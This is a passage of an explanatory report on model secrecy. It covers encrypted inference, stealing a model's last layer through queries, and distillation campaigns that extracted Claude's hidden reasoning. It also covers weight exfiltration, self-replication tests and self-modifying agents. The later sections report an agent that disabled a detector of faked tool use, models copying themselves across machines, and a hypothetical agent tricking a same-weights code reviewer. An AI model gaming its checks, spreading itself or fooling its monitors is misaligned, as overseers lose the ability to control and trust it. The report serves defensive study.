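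In the 2010 post *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed running an untrusted AI under such encryption, so that it could not affect the outside world while it worked on a safe successor. The main objection is that someone must eventually decrypt the AI's answers and act on them, and a hostile AI could craft its answers to do harm.

### Splitting a secret between machines

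Secure multi-party computation (MPC) can hide the weights and the input without encrypting them under one key. The developer splits each weight into two random-looking shares and gives one share to each of two machines run by different companies. The customer does the same with the input.

Suppose the machines calculate with whole numbers and keep only the last four digits. A weight of 7 might be split into the shares 4,831 and 5,176, which add up to 10,007, or 7 when only the last four digits are kept. An input of 5 might be split into 9,210 and 795. Either share alone is a random number. To add the weight and the input, each machine adds its own two shares, which gives 4,041 and 5,971. These add up to 10,012, or 12.

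Multiplication takes more work. A common method uses a helper, who picks two random numbers a and b in advance and gives each machine shares of a, b and ab. To multiply x by y, the machines jointly reveal only the differences d = x − a and e = y − b. Since a and b are random, d and e tell the machines nothing about x and y. The product is

xy = ab + d·b + e·a + d·e

Each machine can calculate its share of the right-hand side. With x = 7, y = 5, a = 3 and b = 9, the differences x − a and y − b are 4 and −4, and the sum is 27 + 36 − 12 − 16 = 35. The helper has to supply new random numbers for every multiplication, because reusing them would reveal how the secrets are related.

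If the two operators collude, they can add their shares and recover every weight and every input. They can do this without changing the computation, so the developer may never notice. An intruder who breaks into both machines can do the same. The helper must stay independent too, because anyone who knows a and sees d can calculate x.

Using more machines can help protect against collusion. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) describes Shamir's secret sharing, in which any t + 1 machines can rebuild a secret, but up to t operators can collude without learning it. Most MPC systems for language models also rely on every machine following the protocol, and protecting against machines that deviate from it adds overhead.

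The developer and the customer can also be the two parties themselves. Each then keeps its own secret, so neither has to trust an outside operator, but the customer's computer has to take part in the whole computation.

### What encrypted inference costs

Published measurements are hard to compare. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 62 systems and found that only one of 1,891 possible pairs was directly comparable. The systems in the other pairs differed, for example, in what they kept secret or which overheads they counted.

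Many of the fastest systems hide only the customer's prompt. Fan and colleagues keep the weights unencrypted on the server and state that they don't protect them. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) also treats the weights as public by default. The figures for such systems are a lower limit for a developer who wants to hide a model.

The table shows recent FHE results and three older systems from Das and colleagues' review. SIGMA uses two machines and a helper, PUMA uses three machines, and BumbleBee combines MPC with homomorphic encryption between two parties.

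| System | Model | Hardware | Time | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHE, Park and colleagues, January 2026 | Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 8 RTX 4090 GPUs | 85 s to read the prompt, 33 s per output token | Encrypted prompt and answer |
| FHE, Fan and colleagues, September 2026 | Llama-3, 8 billion | 1 H100 GPU | 366 s to read 128 tokens | Encrypted prompt and answer |
| FHE, You and colleagues, November 2026 | Llama-3, 8 billion | 8 RTX PRO 6000 GPUs | 21.6 s to read 128 tokens | Encrypted prompt and answer |
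| MPC, SIGMA, 2024 | 7 to 13 billion | GPUs | 23–38 s per token | 12–19 GB, plus 255–419 GB of keys |
| MPC, PUMA, 2023 | 7 billion | 20-gigabit network | 164 s per token | 2.1 GB per token |
| Combined, BumbleBee, 2025 | 7 billion | Ordinary processors | 832 s per token | 5.6 GB per token |

A model can read all the tokens of a prompt together, but it must write its answer one token at a time. The figure of 33 seconds per token comes from *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026). At that speed, a 200-word answer would take about two and a half hours. The team extrapolated the per-token time from a measurement of one of the model's 32 layers and left out the step that selects the next token. Its system accepts prompts of up to 4,096 tokens but encrypts only the last 128.

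In the tests of confidential GPUs described earlier, an unencrypted model of similar size took 4.5 milliseconds per token on one GPU. Park and colleagues' system, running on eight GPUs of an older type, is about 7,000 times slower. *SoK* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026) likewise puts the gap between FHE and ordinary inference at about four orders of magnitude. Das and colleagues estimate three to five orders of magnitude for FHE and MPC together. A well-configured enclave slows inference by only a few percent. The MPC figures are best read as rough magnitudes, because *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) gives about 8 minutes per token for BumbleBee, while Das and colleagues give almost 14.

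SIGMA's helper has to prepare keys in advance, and the machines can use them only once. Delivering the keys at 9.4 gigabits per second takes four to six minutes, about ten times as long as the computation. Ma and colleagues made this type of system 1.24 to 1.5 times faster and its keys 20–24% smaller in tests on BERT and GPT-style models.

FHE has improved faster. A 2025 system called THOR took about ten minutes per input to run BERT-Base, a small language model from 2018, on an A100 GPU. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cut this to 24.6 seconds on the same type of GPU, and to 4.9 seconds on eight H100s. But the largest model that any system in Das and colleagues' review ran under full protection with all its weights in use has 13 billion weights, and that record dates from 2024. For a model with 70 billion, they project between two minutes and more than two hours per token, depending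 on the method.

### Which steps are slow

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, consists of many similar layers. Each layer multiplies its data by tables of weights, compares the tokens with each other (a step called attention), and applies several nonlinear functions. The multiplications normally take most of the time, but the nonlinear functions become disproportionately slow under encryption.

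One of these functions, softmax, turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. It needs exponentials and division, and another function needs a square root. CKKS can only add and multiply, so programmers replace these functions with polynomials. A wider range of inputs or a more precise result requires more multiplications, so the machine has to refresh the noise more often.

This problem is worse in language models because a few of their internal values are far larger than the rest. Park and colleagues shrink the range by adding fixed tokens before the prompt and spreading large values over many positions. Fan and colleagues build on these methods and use less precise polynomials where the lost precision does little harm. In a test without encryption, their polynomials raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, only from 12.67 to 12.79.

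In MPC, comparisons are the main difficulty. Many approximations start by testing whether a number is above some threshold. Neither machine has the number itself, so the two may have to work through its binary digits together, exchanging messages at each stage. Methods with many rounds of messages become much slower when the machines are far apart. SIGMA needs fewer messages because its keys contain prepared comparisons, which is also why the keys are so large.

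The slowest step also depends on the system and the length of the prompt. In Park and colleagues' system, attention took 61% of the time for each output token. Fan and colleagues' system read only 128 tokens. In a typical layer, attention took 1.4 of 11.1 seconds, refreshing the noise took 2.3 seconds, and multiplying by the weights, together with one nonlinear function, took about half the time. In an earlier layout, most of the multiplication time was spent converting the weights into a suitable format, and reusing the converted weights removed most of that time.

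Encrypting the weights as well would make these multiplications much slower. In one layer that Fan and colleagues measured, the multiplications by unencrypted weights took 5.3 seconds. There were about 200 times fewer multiplications within attention, where both numbers are encrypted, but they took 0.8 seconds, so each one took roughly 30 times as long. If the same ratio held for encrypted weights, reading 128 tokens would take about an hour and a half instead of six minutes.

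## How much can be learned from a program's outputs alone?

Encryption can hide a model from the machine that runs it, but the model's customers still receive readable answers. Some programs can be worked out from a handful of answers, however well their code is hidden, while others reveal almost nothing in millions. Language models lie in between. In 2024 researchers recovered one layer of two commercial models by querying them, but saw no way to reach the layers below. A competitor can still train its own model on the answers, without needing the weights. Anthropic says that five Chinese companies collected about 190 million exchanges with its models in the spring and summer of 2026.

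### Formulas and ciphers

Two queries were enough to work out the delivery fee described earlier, which had one input. With n inputs, the formula becomes

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = c₀ + c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ

and a user needs n + 1 queries. Suppose a carrier charges by weight, distance and number of parcels:

```
weight 0, distance 0, parcels 0  →  4
weight 1, distance 0, parcels 0  →  6
weight 0, distance 1, parcels 0  →  9
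weight 0, distance 0, parcels 1  →  5
```

The first answer is the fixed charge, and subtracting it from each of the others gives the rates 2, 5 and 1. The user can now write an equivalent program. If the carrier's program rejects zeros, four other inputs will work if they give four independent equations.

Obfuscation can't hide the formula, because even a virtual black box reveals whatever can be worked out from its outputs, and here that includes every constant. The carrier could therefore publish the formula and still satisfy the definition of virtual black-box obfuscation.

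A cipher such as AES is at the other extreme. Someone who has seen it encrypt a million blocks of their choice under a secret key knows that a new block will give a different result from all of those, because AES never encrypts two different blocks to the same result under the same key. Nobody knows a practical way to predict anything more about the new result.

How much can be learned depends on whether a program's outputs on some inputs help predict its outputs on others. With a language model they help a lot, since a model that explains one tax rule clearly will probably explain the next in much the same way. Agents in ProgramBench relied on similar regularities to rebuild ordinary software. But a model's exact weights are much harder to work out than its general behavior, because there are billions of weights and nonlinear steps separate the layers.

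Small neural networks are easier to reconstruct from their outputs. Many use only one nonlinear function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so the network behaves like a linear formula until one of its internal values changes sign. An attacker can find the inputs where this happens by making small changes, and measure the slope on either side. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) explains why such attacks don't work on commercial language models. The inputs are tokens, which an attacker can't change slightly, and the models are much larger, use other kinds of operations and return rounded outputs.

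### Recovering the last layer

Carlini and colleagues attacked from the other end. A language model condenses the text so far into a list v of h numbers, where h is called the hidden width. It then multiplies v by a table of weights W to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

z = W·v

The list z is much longer than v. In Llama 7B, for example, v has 4,096 entries (the model's hidden width), while z has 32,000, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The 32,000 scores therefore can't vary independently.

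A toy model might have a hidden width of 2 and a vocabulary of three tokens, and always give the third token a score equal to the sum of the first two. If two prompts produce the scores (2, 3, 5) and (4, 1, 5), the scores for any other prompt are a weighted sum of these, such as (6, 4, 10), which is the first plus the second. An attacker who collects the scores for many prompts in a table will find that its rank, the number of linearly independent rows, is 2, which is the hidden width.

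Real scores contain rounding errors, so no answer is an exact combination of earlier ones. The attacker calculates how far the answers spread in each independent direction, and counts the directions before the spread suddenly drops to almost nothing. On the open model Pythia 1.4B, Carlini and colleagues got a count within one of the true width, 2,048. On the smallest GPT-2, whose width is 768, they counted 757, and then discovered that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

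No commercial interface returned all the scores. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users add a bonus to the scores of tokens they chose. An attacker could give four tokens a bonus large enough to push them into the top five, alongside the token that was normally most likely. Subtracting the bonus then gave the four tokens' scores relative to that token's. To find a width of 2,048, an attacker needs slightly more than 2,048 scores from each of slightly more than 2,048 prompts. That is about 4.2 million scores, or about a million queries at four scores each.

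| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths. The team recovered the whole layer for ada and babbage but did not attempt it for the other models, to protect their weights.

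The attack did not copy even this layer exactly, because it finds the weights W only up to multiplication by an unknown invertible matrix G. A model with last-layer weights W·G gives the same answers if its earlier layers output G⁻¹·v instead of v, since (W·G)·(G⁻¹·v) = W·v. The attack also covers only a small part of a model. The last layer has 32,000 × 4,096 = 131 million weights in Llama 7B, about 2% of the total, and about 0.4% of the total in Llama 65B.

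Later work has made modest progress. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) uses the fact that the model rescales v before the last step, which places all possible scores on a stretched sphere. Fitting that shape determines G up to a rotation or reflection. The paper also shows that an attacker can detect a narrow bottleneck one layer deeper, which reveals something about the model's design but not that layer's weights.

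OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces before the 2024 paper appeared, so that the attack would fail or cost more.

### Copying behavior without weights

In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong model, the teacher, saves its answers, and trains another model, the student, to produce similar ones. The developer doesn't need the teacher's weights, and the student can have a different design and size. Google researchers introduced the method in 2015 for image and speech recognition, and companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, says it is commonly used today to generate training data. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use distillation to build competing models.

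A student learns most from answers that include the teacher's reasoning, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, because it can imitate each step instead of having to work out the steps itself. Providers therefore usually show customers only a summary of the reasoning. The teacher can also score the student's own attempts, and the student can learn from the scores.

### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

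In a February 12 memo to a US House committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models (Taipei Times, 2026). The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* reports that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had hidden their origin behind third-party routers. Also on February 12, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign of over 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning in languages other than English. Google named no company and said such attempts came from businesses and researchers around the world.

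Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) and later in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026) summarizes a letter about Alibaba that Anthropic sent to US lawmakers between those two publications.

| Disclosed | Company | Period | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
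|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for all three companies |
| February | Moonshot | Not given | Over 3.4 million | As above |
| February | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million | As above |
| June | Alibaba | April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| September | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
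| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
| September | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so they can't simply be added. The September report also names SenseTime, which bought recorded conversations from data vendors, and MiniMax, which it says ran a resale service through a shell company to collect them.

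Several of the companies tried to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer by adding a fixed instruction to each request. Claude's interface returns a reference to the hidden reasoning so that Claude can continue that reasoning in the next request. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved this reference, opened a new session with it and got Claude to turn it back into text.

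Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, according to Anthropic. The customers thought they were using Kimi or a DeepSeek model but received Claude's answers, and Moonshot kept at least some of these exchanges for training.

In September three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published their own accusations in a joint advisory (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said the Chinese government probably knew. They also said DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which weren't released until August and September 2025.

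The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Chen and Zhang (2026) note in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba had not answered the state-run Global Times in June. They quote Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who calls distillation a common industry technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back.

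Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, other providers' observations, but it has not published the underlying records. It also has an interest in making these accusations, because it competes with the companies and campaigns for export controls on chips. However, OpenAI and the US agencies accuse some of the same companies.

### How much did the students learn?

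The number of exchanges measures how much text the companies collected, not how much their models improved. Some of that text was not ordinary training data, since Alibaba also used Claude to develop its internal software, and Zhipu used most of one batch of three million exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

If the average exchange contained 1,000 tokens, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 151 billion tokens. Leading models learn from many trillions of tokens, so a collection of this size can't supply most of a model's training data. It could still have a large effect late in training, when developers use much less data to teach a model how to reason and use tools.

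Estimates of how much distillation helps Chinese AI companies vary widely. The US agencies call it the core of the companies' strategy. Toner, who heads a research center on security and technology at Georgetown University, thinks it is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up, and says public information doesn't show how much it contributes. The blog post *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that answers from a leading model give a student model a good start in reasoning, but that losing them would not slow Chinese labs much. Anthropic says it got large gains in its own experiments with fewer exchanges than the companies collected, but gives no figures.

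Test scores don't show whether a model's skills were distilled from another model or came from the company's own work. A White House memo of April 23, 2026 said distilled models match the originals only on selected tests. Lebovic (2026) replied the next day, in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, that this was no longer consistently true, and cited the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1.

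Research on smaller models shows part of what a student learns. *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* (2026) compared a distilled model with one that had learned only by trial and error. The distilled model more often tried several approaches and commented on its own progress. It is less clear whether students keep such habits on unfamiliar problems, and *Where Did This Sentence Come from?* raises the possibility that they return to their old patterns. The most direct evidence would come from training the same student with and without the collected answers, which only the accused companies can do with their own models.

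### Defending against queries

Withholding scores works well against the attack on the last layer, but Carlini and colleagues showed that hiding the probabilities is not enough if users can still add bonuses to tokens. An attacker can raise a token's bonus until the model picks that token, then infer the score from the size of the bonus. The team's best version of this attack needed 3.7 queries per score, compared with a quarter of a query when the probabilities were visible. Removing the bonuses stops all their attacks but takes away a feature that some customers need. A provider can also add noise to the scores, which makes them less useful, or pad the last layer with random values so that the model looks wider than it is. None of these defenses hinders distillation, which needs only the text of the answers.

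Hiding the reasoning makes distillation harder, but so far only for a short time. One unnamed lab tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting Claude's reasoning. Nearly all failed, but the lab built a larger campaign on those that worked. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new accounts from editing the conversation before the hidden reasoning, because such edits were a common way to extract it.

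Rate limits fail mainly because attackers can open more accounts. In the campaign described in the June letter, Alibaba's accounts averaged about 1,150 exchanges each over 45 days, or 26 a day, which is unremarkable for a paying customer. A limit low enough to stop this would also shut out ordinary users. Activity was far more conspicuous at the summer peak, when some 3,500 accounts made nearly three million exchanges a day, or about 860 each.

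Providers therefore look for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of variations on one prompt, shared payment methods or synchronized timing. This has worked in some cases. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and Google says it recognized the campaign against Gemini in real time. But detection has not stopped the practice. When Anthropic banned one group of Alibaba's accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another group. Zhipu gave up on extracting hacking skills from Claude Fable 5 because of its safeguards, then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. The US agencies say Moonshot still obtained significant amounts of Fable 5 data. Toner expects many stricter detection measures to block legitimate customers by mistake.

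Buying conversations from resellers is even harder to stop, because real users wrote the prompts for their own purposes. Uren describes a grey market that sells Chinese customers access to Claude at 70–90% below the official price. Resellers can offer this discount partly because they also sell the customers' conversations to AI companies. When a provider demands proof of identity, agents in this market forge documents or recruit people in poor countries to pass the check in person. Uren expects government measures to have little effect because the trade is so profitable.

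The US agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, and Google says it has defences that can make a student model worse. Neither gives measurements. The agencies say the Chinese companies already check the quality of answers to detect such tampering. A customer whom the provider wrongly suspects would get worse answers without knowing why.

A watermark could help prove copying afterwards. The provider makes its model slightly more likely to pick tokens from a secret half of the vocabulary, which changes with the preceding words. A student model trained on enough of its answers may pick up the same bias. In 10,000 tokens of normal text, about 5,000 would belong to the secret half, give or take 50. Chance would produce 5,200 or more in only about one text in 30,000, so a student that produced that many would stand out. But the attacker can have another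 model reword the answers before training. The student may also have picked up the bias from AI-written text on the public web. The evidence Anthropic lists for its accusations does not include a watermark.

### Programs that run only once

All these defences work only if the provider's server sees the queries. A program that stopped working after one use would limit queries even when someone else ran it on their own computer. The carrier could give each customer one copy of its fee program, and each customer would learn one equation. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum proposed such one-time programs in 2008. They are impossible in ordinary software because the user can copy the file before running it.

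Quantum states can't generally be copied, and reading them can destroy information. One quantum bit can hold two ordinary bits so that a reader can recover either one with a probability of about 85%, but reading one erases the information needed to read the other. Gupte, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On Best-Possible One-Time Programs*, explain why this doesn't protect most ordinary programs. If a program always gives the same answer to the same input, as the carrier's formula does, measuring that answer barely disturbs the quantum state. The user can write the answer down, run the computation backwards to restore the program, and try another input.

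One-time programs are possible for some tasks with random results, such as the single-use signing keys described earlier. Measuring a random result selects one of many possibilities, which can prevent the user from restoring the program to run it again. But if every possible result has something in common, the user can still extract the common part repeatedly. A language model chooses its words partly at random, but if all its likely answers to a question contain the same fact, a one-time version would not protect that fact. Gupte and colleagues also prove, under a standard assumption, that no single method can make every program as close to one-time as possible. They give a method for a narrower class of programs, but only in an idealized model. Running a language model this way would require quantum computers far beyond today's.

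With current technology, a limit on the number of queries has to be enforced by hardware, either the developer's own server or an enclave with a counter that the machine's owner can't reset.

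## Why does it matter whether an AI system can read its own code and weights?

A developer may want to keep a model's workings secret from customers, competitors and data centre operators, and sometimes from the model itself. Most commercial models cannot open the file that holds their weights. This restriction matters mainly because a model that could read the file could also copy it to another machine. Many agents can read the ordinary software around their model. Some experimental agents have become much better at programming by rewriting that software, though one of them also disabled a test it was supposed to pass.

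### What counts as its own code

An AI system has five parts that someone might call its own code.

| Part | What it does | Can the system usually read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine how the model behaves | No, unless its tools reach the file |
| Inference software | Loads the weights and computes each token | Rarely the running copy, though much of this software is public |
| Scaffold | Connects the model to its tools | Often, because it may lie on the disk where the agent works |
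| Instructions | Tell the model how to behave in a particular product | Always |
| Training code | Produces the weights from data | Only if the agent works for its developer |

A model must read its instructions to follow them, so a developer can't hide a system prompt from the model that uses it. The model doesn't receive its weights as text, but an agent whose tools can access the weights file could copy it, as Hintze (2026) notes in *Self-Replicating Language Models*.

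With most commercial models, the agent cannot reach the file that holds its weights. Its tools run on the customer's computer or in a container, while the weights stay in the developer's data centre. The scaffold sends text to the data centre and gets text back.

Open-weight models are an exception, because anyone can download them. If a user runs the model and the agent's tools on the same computer, the agent can open the weights like any other file. Hiding the file would achieve little, since an agent with internet access could download another copy.

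Agents on a user's computer can often read their scaffold too. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is a program that users install, so its files are on the disk where the agent works. Anthropic normally scrambles this code before publishing it. In March 2026 the company accidentally included a source map, a debugging file that translates the scrambled code back into the original. The file revealed about 512,000 lines of code, according to TechSpot. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reports that the security researcher Chaofan Shou found the file on March 31. *Inside Claude Code* reports that programmers had made more than 40,000 copies of the code by the time Anthropic withdrew the package. A similar mistake had exposed the code in 2025, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code*.

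The leak exposed the scaffold but not the weights. It helped competitors and curious programmers, but probably changed little for the agent, which could already open the scrambled version. Current models can reverse-engineer much better protected programs.

Agents that work for their own developer come closest to the training code and the weights. Fortune (2026) reports that by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. A developer can let an agent edit training code but not open the weights, though this separation depends on where the developer keeps the weights. A speaker in the talk *Security* says that some weights are still on researchers' laptops, although he expects developers to move them into data centres.

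### How long a terabyte takes to leave

An agent that can read its weights still needs time to send them outside the facility. A terabyte of weights is 8 × 10¹² bits, which takes 8,000 seconds, or about two hours and 13 minutes, to send at one gigabit (10⁹ bits) per second. At 10 megabits per second, it takes a hundred times as long.

The table assumes one byte per weight. Its first row matches a version of Google's open model Gemma 4, and its last row is for a model with 5 trillion weights. Some leading models may be larger than that, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026).

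| Size of the weights | 1 gigabit per second | 10 megabits per second | 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 gigabytes | 3.5 minutes | 5.8 hours | 2.4 days |
| 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days | 93 days |
| 5 terabytes | 11 hours | 46 days | 15 months |

Developers can exploit these delays by capping the traffic that leaves the machines where the weights are stored. A low cap still leaves room for text, because a token takes up about four bytes and one megabit per second can carry some 30,000 tokens a second. Anyone who tries to send out the weights must either exceed the cap, which sets off an alarm, or continue undetected for weeks.

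Anthropic introduced such caps in 2025 and called them preliminary. It expected to lower them until even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to get the weights out undetected.

The cap can't be arbitrarily low because it has to leave room for the answers to all of a data centre's customers. A thief could also store each weight in half a byte, which would make the model slightly worse but halve the times in the table. Small models can be copied out quickly at any realistic speed. The cap also doesn't prevent an agent from starting a copy of itself on another machine in the same data centre.

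### Could a model set up a copy of itself?

A copied file does nothing until someone runs it, so several groups have tested whether models could also obtain computers and start the copy. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives results for RepliBench, a set of 20 tests of the separate skills involved. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were better at obtaining money and computing power than at starting copies and keeping them running.

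The institute had seen no model try to replicate without being told to. It also points out that a model with all the separate skills might still fail to combine them.

In May 2026, Palisade Research published a test of the whole sequence on machines with known security flaws. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of its attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33%. According to The Decoder, the researchers had both models install Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, because they had no access to their own weights. Two Qwen models that did copy their own weights succeeded in 6–19% and 33% of attempts. The main obstacle to Opus 4.6 copying itself onto such machines was therefore its lack of access to its own weights.

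In a later test at Anthropic, GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, spread to all eight machines of a simulated network in four of five trials (Zhou and Freeman, 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*). Models with 30 billion weights or fewer could complete many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate.

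Nolan reports that Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers had told the models to spread and had left the target machines without passwords. The test is therefore better evidence that a model can set up a working copy than that it can break into a well-protected machine.

A model's size limits where a copy of it can run. Hintze argues that a large model could not currently spread in secret, because the computing power it needs would be easy to notice. This is less reassuring for smaller models, because the Anthropic team ran the 26-billion-weight version of Gemma 4, though slowly, on 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each.

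### Finding its own weak spots

Someone who has a model's weights can search for its weaknesses much faster than someone who can only send it queries. Suppose an attacker wants to find 20 tokens that make a model answer a forbidden request when added to the request. If the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, there are 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 ways to change one of the 20. An attacker limited to queries has to try these changes one at a time, while an attacker with the weights can estimate how much each change would help in a single calculation and then test only the most promising ones.

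The UK AI Security Institute found that its experts broke the safeguards of open-weight models much faster than those of well-defended closed models. Anyone with the weights can also retrain the model cheaply so that it no longer refuses.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of access to the weights, because the user of an open model can also switch off any separate program that monitors it. The safeguards on some poorly defended closed models were bypassed about as quickly as those on the open ones. The developer's effort also made a large difference. The time experts needed to get past the safeguards for certain requests differed by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart.

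An AI system that could analyze its own weights might use that analysis to find inputs that mislead a copy of itself. This would be a particular problem if a developer used copies of a model to supervise one another. Anthropic lists AI-assisted review of code changes among its safeguards. If the agent that wrote a change had the same weights as the reviewer, it could search for a harmless-looking comment that made the reviewer approve the change. This attack remains hypothetical, and the agent would need to run many calculations on the weights, which a developer could notice.

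### An agent that rewrites itself

An agent needs less access to change its scaffold than to change its weights, and researchers have tested this directly. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a simple programming agent that could run commands and edit files. It then went through 80 rounds of changes:

1. The system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions. It favors those with high scores and few descendants.
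2. A model reads the records of that agent's attempts at programming tasks and proposes an improvement.
3. The agent makes the change in its own source code.
4. The system tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves tools for viewing part of a file and for replacing a single passage instead of the whole file. They had also started making several attempts at a task and choosing the best.

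None of this changed the models' weights. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with OpenAI's o3-mini for the Polyglot tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0% in the original scaffold and 59.5% when Zhang and colleagues put it into the best SWE-bench agent, so the improvements were not specific to one model.

In a comparison run, the original agent made all the changes to its successors. Progress slowed much earlier, which suggests that the improved agents were also better at improving themselves. But a run took about two weeks, and the first agent was deliberately basic, so a modern commercial scaffold may leave much less room for improvement.

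In a separate experiment, the team tried to stop the model from faking tool use. During long tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out results for tests it had never run. To detect this, the scaffold recorded each real tool use with special markers. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool.

One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after two changes. Its instructions said not to change the markers, but it removed the code that wrote them, so the detector had nothing to find even if the model still invented results. Another agent scored 1.67 by honest means, such as deleting invented tool results from the model's text.

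Zhang and colleagues hid the detector's code from the agents while the agents modified themselves, because agents that could see it cheated more often. Hiding the code was not enough, because the agent could still alter the records that the detector relied on, as with the replaced clock in METR's tests.

A later system, Live-SWE-Agent, goes further by rewriting its tools while it is working on a task, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) describes how an outsider could manipulate test tasks to lead a self-modifying agent to build a tool that writes insecure code in its later work.

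Agents would find it harder to improve their weights by editing them directly. Hintze tried a version of this with tiny language models of up to about 1.2 million weights. Each model's output was a program that altered a copy of its weights. Over generations, the models broke down, stopped changing, or adapted a little and then stalled. The programs' edits were closer to random mutations than to informed repairs, so a capable agent might do better.

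The practical way to change a large model's weights is to train it further, which requires training code, data and a lot of computing power. An agent working for its developer might have access to all of these. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes an Anthropic post in which Jack Clark writes that each new Claude "could be built by the version before it, without human involvement."

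### What access is good for

The Darwin Gödel Machine also shows why developers might want agents to read their own scaffold. An agent that keeps failing because its editing tool overwrites whole files can find the cause in the tool's source code and fix it. Without that access, it can only report the failure.

Access to a model's internals can also help people supervise it. The UK AI Security Institute compared two ways to detect sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. One used a monitor that read the model's outputs and written reasoning, and the other used a probe, a small program trained to recognize signs of deception in the model's internal activity. On small models, the probes worked well at every level of difficulty, while the monitor became less accurate as tasks got harder. On a larger model that used tools, both became less accurate. AI agents would need some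 access to a model's internals to help develop such probes, and the most relevant model may be their own.

Reading weights is very different from understanding them. Line 3 of Maria's password checker contains the safe code, 7731. A weight might be 0.0173, with nothing in the file to explain its purpose, and a model's knowledge is usually spread over many weights. There are also far too many weights to read. Even if each took only one token, a model with 8 billion weights would fill a working memory of a million tokens 8,000 times, and one with 5 trillion would fill it 5 million times.

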